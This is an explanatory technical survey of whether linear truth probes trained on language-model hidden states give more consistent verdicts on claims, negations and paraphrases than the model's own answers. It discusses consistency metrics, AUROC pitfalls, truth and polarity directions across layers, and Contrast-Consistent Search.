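# Whether truth probes on hidden states reveal more consistent beliefs than a language model's own answers

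## What is being compared when a probe and an answer are tested for consistency?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. When asked whether statements are true, such a model often gives inconsistent answers. It may answer yes to both a claim and its negation, or change its answer when someone rewords the claim. A truth probe is a small classifier, trained on the model's internal activations, that gives a verdict on a statement without the model having to answer. Some researchers hope that probes give more consistent verdicts than the model's answers do, and that these verdicts come closer to something one could call the model's beliefs.

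A model that answers yes to both the claim "Vienna lies on the Danube" and its negation, "Vienna does not lie on the Danube", has contradicted itself. If it then answers no to the paraphrase "The Danube runs through Vienna", it has also contradicted its answer to the original claim.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B short texts that each carry exactly one of three labels, and asked separately "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" Judged by the probability of "yes" as its first word, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in 4. For the label "entailment" (one sentence follows from another), the average probability of "yes" was 0.11 when the question affirmed the label and 0.42 when it denied it, although one of the two statements must be true.

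### Hidden states and the probes that researchers train on them

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, often with thousands of entries, called the hidden state at that layer and position. A 30-layer model produces 300 hidden states for a ten-token sentence, so whoever builds a probe has to choose which ones to use.

A truth probe's performance depends on which layer it reads, because early layers contain little of the information it needs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and trained probes to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Through layer 4, the probes did little better than guessing. Their performance rose through the middle layers and levelled off by layer 16. To avoid picking a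 layer that happened to suit the test set, Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only the training arguments, and this selected layer 18 every time.

To choose which token position to probe, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared two prompts. In one, the model had to judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada"; in the other, "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied single hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and recorded how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The output moved when they copied states over the city's name, over the statement's last word and the full stop after it, or at the very end of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict. They took the states over the last word and full stop to store whether the whole statement is true, and trained their probes there.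 Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used the statement's final token, tried several layers and kept the best.

The training itself is simple. Researchers collect the hidden states h(s) of many statements whose truth they know. Logistic regression then looks for a vector w and a number b such that

p(s) = σ(w·h(s) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The product w·h measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction w, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and b decides where 0.5 falls.

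The difference of class means needs no fitting. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements, μ⁻, from that of the true ones, μ⁺, and uses the result as the direction: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(s) = σ(θ·h(s)). Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction. If the direction of another feature, such as topic, is not orthogonal to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference. The tilted direction separates the training statements well, but it is no longer the direction along which truth varies. The tilt does help with new statements of the same kind as the training set, so for those they restore it with the within-class covariance matrix Σ: p(s) = σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h(s)). On larger models the two methods classified about equally well. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is trained without labels to give opposite, confident verdicts on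 paired texts, so it is a special case in any test of consistency.

Besides a direction, each of these probes has a cut-off, which is easy to overlook. Marks and Tegmark subtract the average hidden state first and leave out the offset b, so a score of zero marks the average statement in the set. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format and found that the direction carried over but the offset shifted, so it reports only differences between probe values. The probabilities also need checking. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a correction on separate statements before it treats a probe's output as a probability.

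### What counts as the model's own answer

There are several ways to take an answer from a model, and they do not agree with one another.

Before outputting a token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Each score is the dot product of the final hidden state h_L and a vector that belongs to the token, so Villuri and colleagues write the margin as m = u·h_L, where u is the difference between the vectors for "yes" and "no". This has the same form as a linear probe, since both project a hidden state onto a direction and compare the result with a threshold. A probe can use any layer, and its direction and threshold come from labelled examples, whereas the margin uses the last layer, a direction that comes from the model's general training, and a threshold of zero.

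In a forced choice, the experimenter takes whichever of the two answer words has the higher score, so the answer depends only on the sign of the margin m between them. P(True) also keeps the strength of the preference. Haller and colleagues show the model six worked examples, ask whether a statement is true or false, and divide the probability of "true" by the summed probabilities of "true" and "false". Because this ratio uses only those two tokens, it equals σ(m). Given the same prompt and answer words, the margin, P(True) and forced choice are therefore the same measurement, with forced choice the least detailed.

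Free text and stated probabilities, by contrast, require the model to write something. For a stated probability, it writes a number such as 0.85. In free text, it may not give the requested answer. Qwen3-8B, the largest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, produced neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 replies. With those replies counted as errors, its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 94.3% under forced choice on the same questions.

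How a model's answers are read out can considerably change how consistent they appear. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B their questions a second time and had it state probabilities instead of reading them from its first word. The average distance between one and the sum of the two probabilities in a contradictory pair fell from 0.293 to 0.122, and the direction of the error reversed. With the first-word readout, the model had mostly rejected both statements in a pair, but with stated probabilities it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. The choice of answer words also matters. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), the verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.479 against the benchmark labels when "No" was the word for "correct", and 0.754 when "0" was.

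A finding that a probe is more consistent than "the answers" therefore applies only to one probe and one way of asking. The inputs usually differ too, since a probe can be applied to the bare statement, while the model needs a question to answer. The probe's threshold is also set using labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark gave their prompting baseline some of the same help by adjusting its threshold so that half the statements counted as true, which improved its score by a few percentage points.

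### Measuring consistency

Write p(s) for the probability that a readout gives to a statement s, p(¬s) for its negation and p(s′) for a paraphrase. Three measures cover most of what researchers report:

- The negation gap of a pair is |p(s) + p(¬s) − 1|. It is 0 when the two probabilities sum to one and 1 at worst.
- The same-verdict share is the share of pairs in which statement and negation fall on the same side of 0.5, so that (p(s) − 0.5)(p(¬s) − 0.5) > 0.
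- The flip share is the share of paraphrases that land on the other side of 0.5 from the original, so that (p(s) − 0.5)(p(s′) − 0.5) < 0.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Claim | Paraphrase | In fact | p(s) | p(¬s) | p(s′) | Gap | Same verdict on s and ¬s | Paraphrase flips verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity | Electricity can pass through copper | true | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.34 | no | no |
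| Vienna lies on the Danube | The Danube runs through Vienna | true | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.44 | yes ("true" twice) | yes |
| Spiders are insects | A spider is a kind of insect | false | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.06 | yes ("false" twice) | no |
| Mercury is larger than Mars | Mars is smaller than Mercury | false | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.02 | no | no |

The mean gap is (0.34 + 0.44 + 0.06 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.215. The same-verdict share is 2 of 4, or 50%, and the flip share is 1 of 4, or 25%.

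The size of the gap doesn't determine whether a pair counts toward the same-verdict share. The copper row has a large gap but no contradiction, since 0.62 and 0.04 lie on opposite sides of 0.5. The spider row has a tiny gap, yet the readout labels both the claim and its negation false. Averaging the gaps before taking the absolute value also lets positive and negative gaps cancel. The four signed gaps are −0.34, +0.44, −0.06 and −0.02, which average to 0.005 and make the readout look almost perfect. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, take the absolute value within each pair for this reason.

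The signed figure is still useful because it shows a lean towards one answer word. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asks a model whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, then adds the two probabilities of "yes" and subtracts one. It treats the result as a preference for a token rather than a verdict, since answering "no" to one question is the opposite moral judgment from answering "no" to the other. The lean was at most 6.6 percentage points on its moral questions.

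Negation and paraphrase are separate tests, and a readout can do much worse on one than on the other. Imel and Qi had three small open models report probabilities for claims with exactly two possible outcomes. The negation gap was two to ten times as large as the change a paraphrase produced.

When a model samples its words at random from its own probabilities, it can answer the same question differently on two runs. Imel and Qi give the case of two reports that are each 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. Their averages sum to exactly one, but the sum of two single draws misses one by 0.3 on average. A linear probe has no such noise, since the same text gives the same hidden state and the same score. A comparison that uses one sampled answer per question would therefore count this randomness as inconsistency in the model's answers.

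These tests check only a small part of what probability theory requires. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a list of probabilities q₁, …, qₙ for events E₁, …, Eₙ coherent if there is a single probability measure P with qᵢ = P(Eᵢ) for every i. A claim and its negation are the case with two events, and a model that passes this test can still be incoherent on other sets of events. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its mean negation gap was only 0.064, but the probabilities it gave to three mutually exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average.

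### Why consistency alone is cheap

The Mercury row passes all three tests, and it is wrong throughout. Mercury is smaller than Mars.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, depends only loosely on consistency. If a readout gives a claim and its negation the same verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is right; if it gives them opposite verdicts, both are right or both are wrong. Accuracy over claims and negations together therefore lies between r/2 and 1 − r/2, where r is the share of pairs given the same verdict. A perfectly consistent readout (r = 0) can score anywhere from 0 to 100%. In the table, r is 0.5, so accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. It is 50%, because both verdicts are right for copper, one is right for each of Vienna and spiders, and neither is right for Mercury.

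A readout can be consistent without being informative. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement has a negation gap of zero, and its output never changes under paraphrase. Imel and Qi point out that its Brier loss, the squared distance between the probability and the truth value (1 or 0), is 0.25 on every statement. An output of 0.5 can't be ruled out as incoherent, because it is the right credence for a fair coin toss, as Hess and Levine note, but it gives no information about whether Vienna lies on the Danube.

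A probe that always outputs "true" has a flip share of zero as well. The negation test detects this because the probe's same-verdict share is 100%. The bias measure in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also detects it. This measure is accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes minus accuracy on questions whose right answer is no, so always answering yes scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

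A readout that only checks for the word "not", outputting 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one, is harder to catch. Its gap and same-verdict share are both zero, and it never flips as long as the paraphrases keep "not" where it was. It is also fully confident, so requiring confidence as well as consistency does not exclude it. It gets both verdicts right for every true claim and both wrong for every false one. Its accuracy therefore equals the share of claims that are true, and detecting the problem requires knowing which claims those are.

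Calibration is also distinct from consistency. A readout is calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which it assigns 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other value. Because calibration is an average over many statements, a calibrated readout can still assign a claim and its negation probabilities that don't sum to 1. Suppose a readout assigns 1 to every true claim, 0 to every false claim, and 0.5 to every negation. If half of the negations are true, the readout is perfectly calibrated, yet its gap is 0.5 on every pair. A readout can also be consistent but poorly calibrated, for example if it assigns 0.99 to many false claims and 0.01 to their negations.

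Confidence also distorts the comparison. Li and colleagues observe that a system which answers close to 0 or 1 can have only a small gap as long as its two verdicts are opposite, so it looks more coherent than a less confident system. They therefore compared Jev and Qwen3.8-27B only on the 253 pairs where both gave the claim a similar probability. Jev's mean gap was 0.028 and that of Qwen's first-word readout was still 0.257, so confidence doesn't explain that difference. A comparison between a sharply trained probe and a less confident answer needs the same control.

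### What AUROC leaves out

Many probing papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes written AUC) instead of any of these measures. It is the chance that a readout f scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, P(f(s⁺) > f(s⁻)). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to all of them doesn't change it.

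A model's scores can have a high AUROC even when its verdicts are useless. Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B judge 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and the model answered YES to every one, for an accuracy of 50%. The logit margins from the same prompts had an AUROC of 0.887. Valid conclusions mostly got higher margins than invalid ones, but all the margins were above zero, the threshold for YES. Correcting this offset by moving the threshold to a fitted value raised accuracy to 81%.

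With negations there is a further trap, because researchers often compute AUROC for affirmative and negated statements separately. Here is an invented readout that ranks perfectly within each polarity:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity (true) | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Spiders are insects (false) | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The true affirmative statement scores higher than the false one, 0.95 to 0.75. The true negated statement, "Spiders are not insects", also scores higher than the false one, 0.55 to 0.25. The AUROC is therefore 1 within each group. With a shared threshold of 0.5, however, the readout accepts both "Spiders are insects" and "Spiders are not insects". With a lower threshold, it still accepts both. With a threshold above 0.75, it rejects both, and with one between 0.55 and 0.75, it accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Pooling all four statements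 gives an AUROC of 0.75, which is at least some sign of the problem.

Using two thresholds, for instance 0.85 for affirmative statements and 0.40 for negated ones, would fully fix the problem, but it requires knowing which kind each statement is. Subtracting each group's average score from the scores in that group requires the same information.

Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements in various ways, trained new probes on each altered set, and measured AUROC. Negating the statements barely changed the AUROC of their non-linear probe, a small neural network, and they conclude that the model's representations are robust to negation. That is reasonable as a claim about what information the hidden states hold. But it doesn't settle whether one probe with one threshold would assign opposite labels to a claim and its negation, because they trained a separate probe on the negated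 statements and AUROC doesn't use a threshold.

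## Does a probe trained on plain statements read their negations correctly?

A probe trained only on affirmative statements often misreads their negations. It can separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly and still rank their negations backwards. Whether this happens depends on the model and the layer the probe reads. Adding negated statements to the training set removes most of the problem.

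### The tests of 2023

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell described an early truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The probe was a small four-layer neural network rather than a linear classifier. Their 6,084 statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, and few contained a negation. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. It did well on the held-out topics, which suggested that it had learned something general about truth.

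To check this, Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) rebuilt the probe on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. They read the hidden state at the last word of each statement in layers 52, 56 and 60, trained ten probes for each topic and layer, and kept the best. Then they negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%.

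| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, retrained | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Without retraining, five of the six accuracies on negations were worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negation wrong whenever it got the original right, so it would score about 18% on negated facts at layer 56. The actual probe scored 37.3%, so the negation changed some of its verdicts, but too few.

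These accuracies also limit how often the probe contradicted itself, because when it gives a statement and its negation the same verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. If the negated statements were typical of their topic, accuracies of 82.1% and 37.3% mean the probe contradicted itself on at least 45% of pairs (the difference between the accuracies) and at most 81% (the sum of the error rates).

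Levinstein and Herrmann retrained the probes on all the affirmative statements, including those they had negated for the test, plus negations from the other topic. Accuracy rose above 50% in every case but never exceeded 63%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training set but not elsewhere. They also thought that adding more negations to the training set would probably improve the probes.

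Marks and Tegmark obtained better results that year with linear probes on the LLaMA-2 models. They compared a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with one also trained on their negations. Adding the negations raised average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because what the probe learned from negated sentences about cities carried over to negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'".

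A probe trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" also transferred better than one trained on the "larger" statements alone, so the effect did not require the word "not". On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison scored above 95% on the affirmative Spanish statements.

Marks and Tegmark explain the gain by features such as close association, which correlate with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. For example, Paris and France are closely associated, and "Paris is in France" is true while "Paris is not in France" is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can do very well by relying on association. When the training set contains both kinds of statement, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to rely on a different feature.

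The probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the texts show the same reversal. A statement's log probability correlated with its truth at 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations, and at 0.95 for the Spanish statements and −0.89 for their negations. But the truth probes must pick up more than plausibility, because probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the probable statements tend to be false.

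Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, but the idea of a feature that reverses under negation has stayed more relevant.

### A direction that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned that idea into a formula. They collected true and false statements on six topics, negated each one with "not", and recorded the hidden state at the final token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They then approximated every hidden state as

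h ≈ μ + t·G + t·p·P.

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average hidden state of all statements with the same topic and polarity. Bürger and colleagues found the vectors G and P by least squares. G, the general truth direction, points from false to true for both polarities. P, the polarity-sensitive direction, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

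The product t·p is the truth value of the statement with "not" taken out. "Vienna does not lie on the Danube" is false (t = −1) and negated (p = −1), so t·p = 1, the truth value of "Vienna lies on the Danube". The P part of the hidden state therefore depends on whether Vienna and the Danube belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims. It behaves just like Marks and Tegmark's close association.

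A small example shows how this affects a probe. It omits μ and assumes that G and P are orthogonal, with |G|² = 1 and |P|² = 4. The last three columns give each statement's score for a probe pointing along G + P, along G, or along P, with zero as the threshold for "true".

| Statement | t | p | Hidden state | Along G + P | Along G | Along P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna lies on the Danube | 1 | 1 | G + P | 5 | 1 | 4 |
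| Vienna does not lie on the Danube | −1 | −1 | −G + P | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Spiders are insects | −1 | 1 | −G − P | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Spiders are not insects | 1 | −1 | G − P | −3 | 1 | −4 |

If the training set contains only affirmative statements, the true ones have the hidden state G + P and the false ones −G − P. The difference of class means then points along G + P. On affirmative statements the probe is perfect. For a true negated statement its score is

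(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|² = 1 − 4 = −3,

and for a false negated statement it is 3. The probe therefore calls both "Vienna lies on the Danube" and its negation true, and it calls both "Spiders are insects" and its negation false. It contradicts itself on every pair. It does so with confidence, since σ(5) = 0.99 and σ(3) = 0.95, which makes the negation gap for Vienna 0.95.

Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. The true statements score 5 and −3 and the false ones 3 and −5, so even the best threshold misclassifies one of the four. Qwen3-0.6B answering YES to everything was a milder fault, because a new threshold largely corrected it. Here the probe scores the false negated statement above the true one. The AUROC is 1 on the affirmative statements, 0 on the negated ones, and 0.75 on all four together, which on its own might look like moderate success.

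The result depends on whether G or P is longer. If |G|² were 4 and |P|² were 1, the same training would give true negated statements a score of 3 and false ones a score of −3, so the probe would classify them all correctly. If G and P were equally long, all negated statements would score zero. G and P don't have to be orthogonal for this, because the cross terms in (G + P)·(G − P) cancel. Bürger and colleagues made the two directions orthogonal only to draw them in a plane.

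Training on both plain and negated statements changes the probe's direction. The true statements have hidden states G + P and G − P, which average to G, and the false ones average to −G. The difference of class means therefore points along G, and the probe classifies every statement in the table correctly. This explains the benefit Marks and Tegmark saw from adding negations.

A probe along P would be the worst choice because it gives a statement and its negation exactly the same score. Whatever the threshold, it labels both statements in every pair true or both false.

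Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions by fitting them on five topics and measuring AUROC on the sixth. G's AUROC was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. P's was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as the formula predicts. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and other LLaMA models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

They also checked whether two directions were enough. They averaged the hidden states of true statements and of false statements within each dataset, and found that two components explained more than 60% of the remaining variation. These components nearly coincided with G and P. No third component of similar size appeared when they added statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements translated into German. In the raw hidden states, however, the two components explained only about 10% of the variation,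 so most of that variation is unrelated to either component.

When Bürger and colleagues removed both G and P from the hidden states, a linear classifier could still separate true from false city statements, presumably by using features that track truth only for cities. A probe trained on a single topic can therefore go wrong by picking up either P or topic-specific features like these.

### How many contradictions an AUROC allows

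Most of the evidence on negation is reported as AUROC, which does not depend on the probe's threshold but still limits how often the probe can contradict itself. Suppose a probe judges every affirmative statement correctly and half of the negations are true. The probe then contradicts itself on a statement and its negation exactly when it gets the negation wrong.

- If the AUROC on negations is 1, the share of contradictory pairs lies between 0 and a half. It is 0 when the threshold falls between the true and the false negations, and a half when all the negations land on one side of it.
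- If the AUROC on negations is 0, the share lies between a half and 1, wherever the threshold is.
- If the probe ranks negations at random, it contradicts itself on about half of the pairs.

An AUROC near 0 thus proves widespread contradiction, while an AUROC near 1 means only that the probe can be consistent, depending on the threshold.

Bürger and colleagues faced this problem because their formula subtracts a separate average μ for affirmative and for negated statements, but a new statement has no polarity label. Without that correction, affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds along G. Their classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), therefore also learns a direction from negated to affirmative statements and uses logistic regression to combine the scores along that direction and G. In effect, it estimates the polarity from the hidden state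 and adjusts the threshold to match.

On topics left out of training, TTPD reached 93.9% accuracy on affirmative and negated statements. Ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement reached 94.6%, so TTPD brought no gain on this test. The share of contradictory pairs can be at most twice the error rate, so averaged over topics it is at most about 12% for TTPD and 11% for logistic regression. Both limits are far below the 45% or more that Levinstein and Herrmann's figures imply for facts at layer 56.

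A misplaced threshold caused many of the remaining errors. TTPD misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 affirmative city statements, although G ranked every true one above every false one (an AUROC of 1). All of these errors were false statements classified as true, such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia". Misplaced thresholds also caused errors on negated statements about cities and Spanish words. Bürger and colleagues' examples of these errors are also false statements, such as "The city of Kalininskiy is not in Russia".

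If a probe errs only on false statements, each error creates a contradiction, because the probe calls both the false statement and its true counterpart true. On that assumption, the 200 errors alone would make about 13% of the city pairs contradictory, despite the perfect ranking.

A threshold can also be wrong without causing contradictions. If it is too low for affirmative statements and too high for negated ones, the probe can accept "Spiders are insects" and reject "Spiders are not insects". These two judgments are consistent with each other, but both are wrong.

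### Does it depend on the model?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation. They argue that the inconsistency is in the language model, not the probe, and that it shrinks as models become more capable.

They tested eight Llama models, from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on the six topics Bürger and colleagues had used. For each topic they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements, so the facts stayed the same and only the wording changed. They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, the difference of class means, a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the two classes), and a neural network of Azaria and Mitchell's type.

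| Model | Topics on which the probes passed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but the pass mark is very low. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A probe that barely passes ranks a true negation above a false one only about half the time. Even if it judged every affirmative statement correctly, it would still give the same verdict to a statement and its negation in about half of the pairs. Six passes out of six therefore show that the probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct no longer tended to rank false negations above true ones, but not that they give opposite verdicts to a statement and its negation.

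Their other evidence does support the view that part of the cause is in the model. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost alike, so the choice of probe mattered little. They also trained probes on statements about animals using a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes alone did not produce the separation.

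Still, all four kinds of probe were trained on the same affirmative statements. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, a probe fails on negations when P is longer than G in the model's hidden states and the training set gives no way to tell them apart. A better model can remove the first condition, and a better training set can remove the second. Bao and colleagues stress one half of this explanation, and Levinstein and Herrmann stress the other.

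### Does it depend on the layer?

Bao and colleagues probed a single layer in each model, as Bürger and colleagues had done. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) instead trained a linear probe at every layer on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

The probes, which were trained without any negations, were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 but high in the middle layers.

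To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states P and G each accounted for. At layer 7, P accounted for about 0.38 and G for about 0.10. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, G accounted for more than P, and P's share was shrinking.

In a balanced set of statements, the variation along G is |G|² and the variation along P is |P|², so these shares imply a ratio of |P|² to |G|² of about 3.8 at layer 7, close to the 4 in the worked example. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore rank negations backwards at layer 7, at chance around layer 12, and correctly once G is longer than P. The measured AUROC follows this pattern.

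Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had already seen signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B. In their plots of early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and the negations of those statements separated along the same axis in the opposite direction. The two directions were perpendicular further on and aligned in later layers. The formula gives the same sequence as |P|² falls from above |G|² to below it.

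The early-layer probes' AUROC near 0 on negated statements means that they separate true negations from false ones very well, but in the wrong order. The early hidden states must therefore already carry the information that Paris is in France, but not the effect of "not" on the truth of the whole sentence. This result doesn't quite fit Poulis and colleagues' description of the probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity. A probe that detected only the word "not" would give all negated statements similar scores, so its AUROC on them would be about 0.5.

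In early layers, a probe has near-perfect scores on affirmative statements but an AUROC near 0 on negations. Whatever its threshold, it therefore gives contradictory verdicts on a statement and its negation for roughly half of the pairs or more. In later layers, its verdicts could be fully consistent, but Poulis and colleagues report only AUROC, which doesn't establish how often they are.

The choice of layer may also explain part of Bao and colleagues' trend. They read layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, the layer where Poulis and colleagues found G and P equally strong in the instruct version. Probes trained on affirmative statements should rank negations near chance there, and small differences between topics would then determine which ones pass, so four passes out of six is about what one would expect. Probes at a deeper layer of the same model might have passed on all six. If so, some of the apparent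 difference in capability would come from how far the chosen layer lies past the transition. None of these studies tested this directly.

Recovery on negations doesn't extend to every kind of statement. At layer 25, the probe trained on simple city statements also ranked statements joined by "and" correctly, but it did much worse on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on easier counting statements hardly helped. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A probe that handles "not" correctly may therefore accept both "exactly 2" and "exactly 3" for the same list.

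### A small model in 2026

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small language models, found the same reversal in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (true and false, affirmative and negated) and tested on facts held out of training. At layer 14 of 28, the direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, fitted on both kinds of statement, reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

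He also fitted a truth direction on the negated statements alone. Its cosine with the affirmative direction was −0.415, so the two pointed partly in opposite directions. In the formula, the negated direction is G − P and the affirmative direction is G + P. If G and P are orthogonal, the cosine between these two directions is (|G|² − |P|²) / (|G|² + |P|²), so a value of −0.415 means that |P|² was about 2.4 times |G|². P was still clearly dominant halfway through this small model.

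In another test, Vicidomini didn't tell the method which statements were negated. He took pairs of a true and a false statement, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and used a singular value decomposition to find the direction along which these differences were largest. With affirmative and negated pairs mixed together, that direction had a cosine of 0.959 with P and only 0.157 with G. The formula predicts this whenever P is longer than G, because the strongest contrast between true and false statements is then the one that reverses under negation. A probe that reads along this direction would give almost the same score to a statement and its negation.

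This polarity test covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about large models, and it doesn't show that small models never recover. Vicidomini chose layer 14 by its performance on affirmative statements, which can easily select a layer where P still dominates. Poulis and colleagues report strong transfer among simple facts, negations and conjunctions in two Gemma models and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. A later layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B might do better too. Anyone who wants consistent verdicts from a probe therefore has to check negations when choosing the layer, because accuracy on affirmative statements doesn't show whether the probe reads negations correctly.

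Levinstein and Herrmann's old result fits this account less well. They read layers 52 to 60 of LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, so they were well past the middle, yet their probes still did worse than chance on most negations. The trend Bao and colleagues found suggests that LLaMA 30b may have been too weak to complete the transition. The flexible neural-network probes may also have learned features of particular topics, like those Bürger and colleagues found after removing G and P. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing LLaMA 30b layer by layer with linear probes.

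## What does a probe's consistency show if its training built the consistency in?

If training rewards a probe for giving opposite verdicts to a statement and its negation, opposite verdicts on similar pairs show only that the training worked. This affects Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) most, because it optimises consistency directly. Probes that learn from labels are affected less, though training on consistent labels also encourages consistent verdicts. For either kind of probe, more useful evidence comes from its errors and from its verdicts on logical relations not covered in training.

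### How CCS works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without telling the probe which statements are true, since people may not know the right answers themselves. They proposed to search for truth by its logical structure. A clear-cut question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer, and they expected few other features in a model to behave like that. CCS turns the idea into a training method:

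1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One of the two is true, but the method never learns which.
2. Run both texts through the model and take the hidden state at the last token of each.
3. Normalise the two sets separately. Subtract the average "yes" state from every "yes" state, and the average "no" state from every "no" state. Without this step, a probe could be perfectly consistent just by detecting the word "Yes".
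4. Train a probe p(x) = σ(θ·h(x) + b) on the normalised states to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs. The consistency loss is [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]², and the confidence loss is min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².
5. Answer each question with the averaged prediction ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))], where anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

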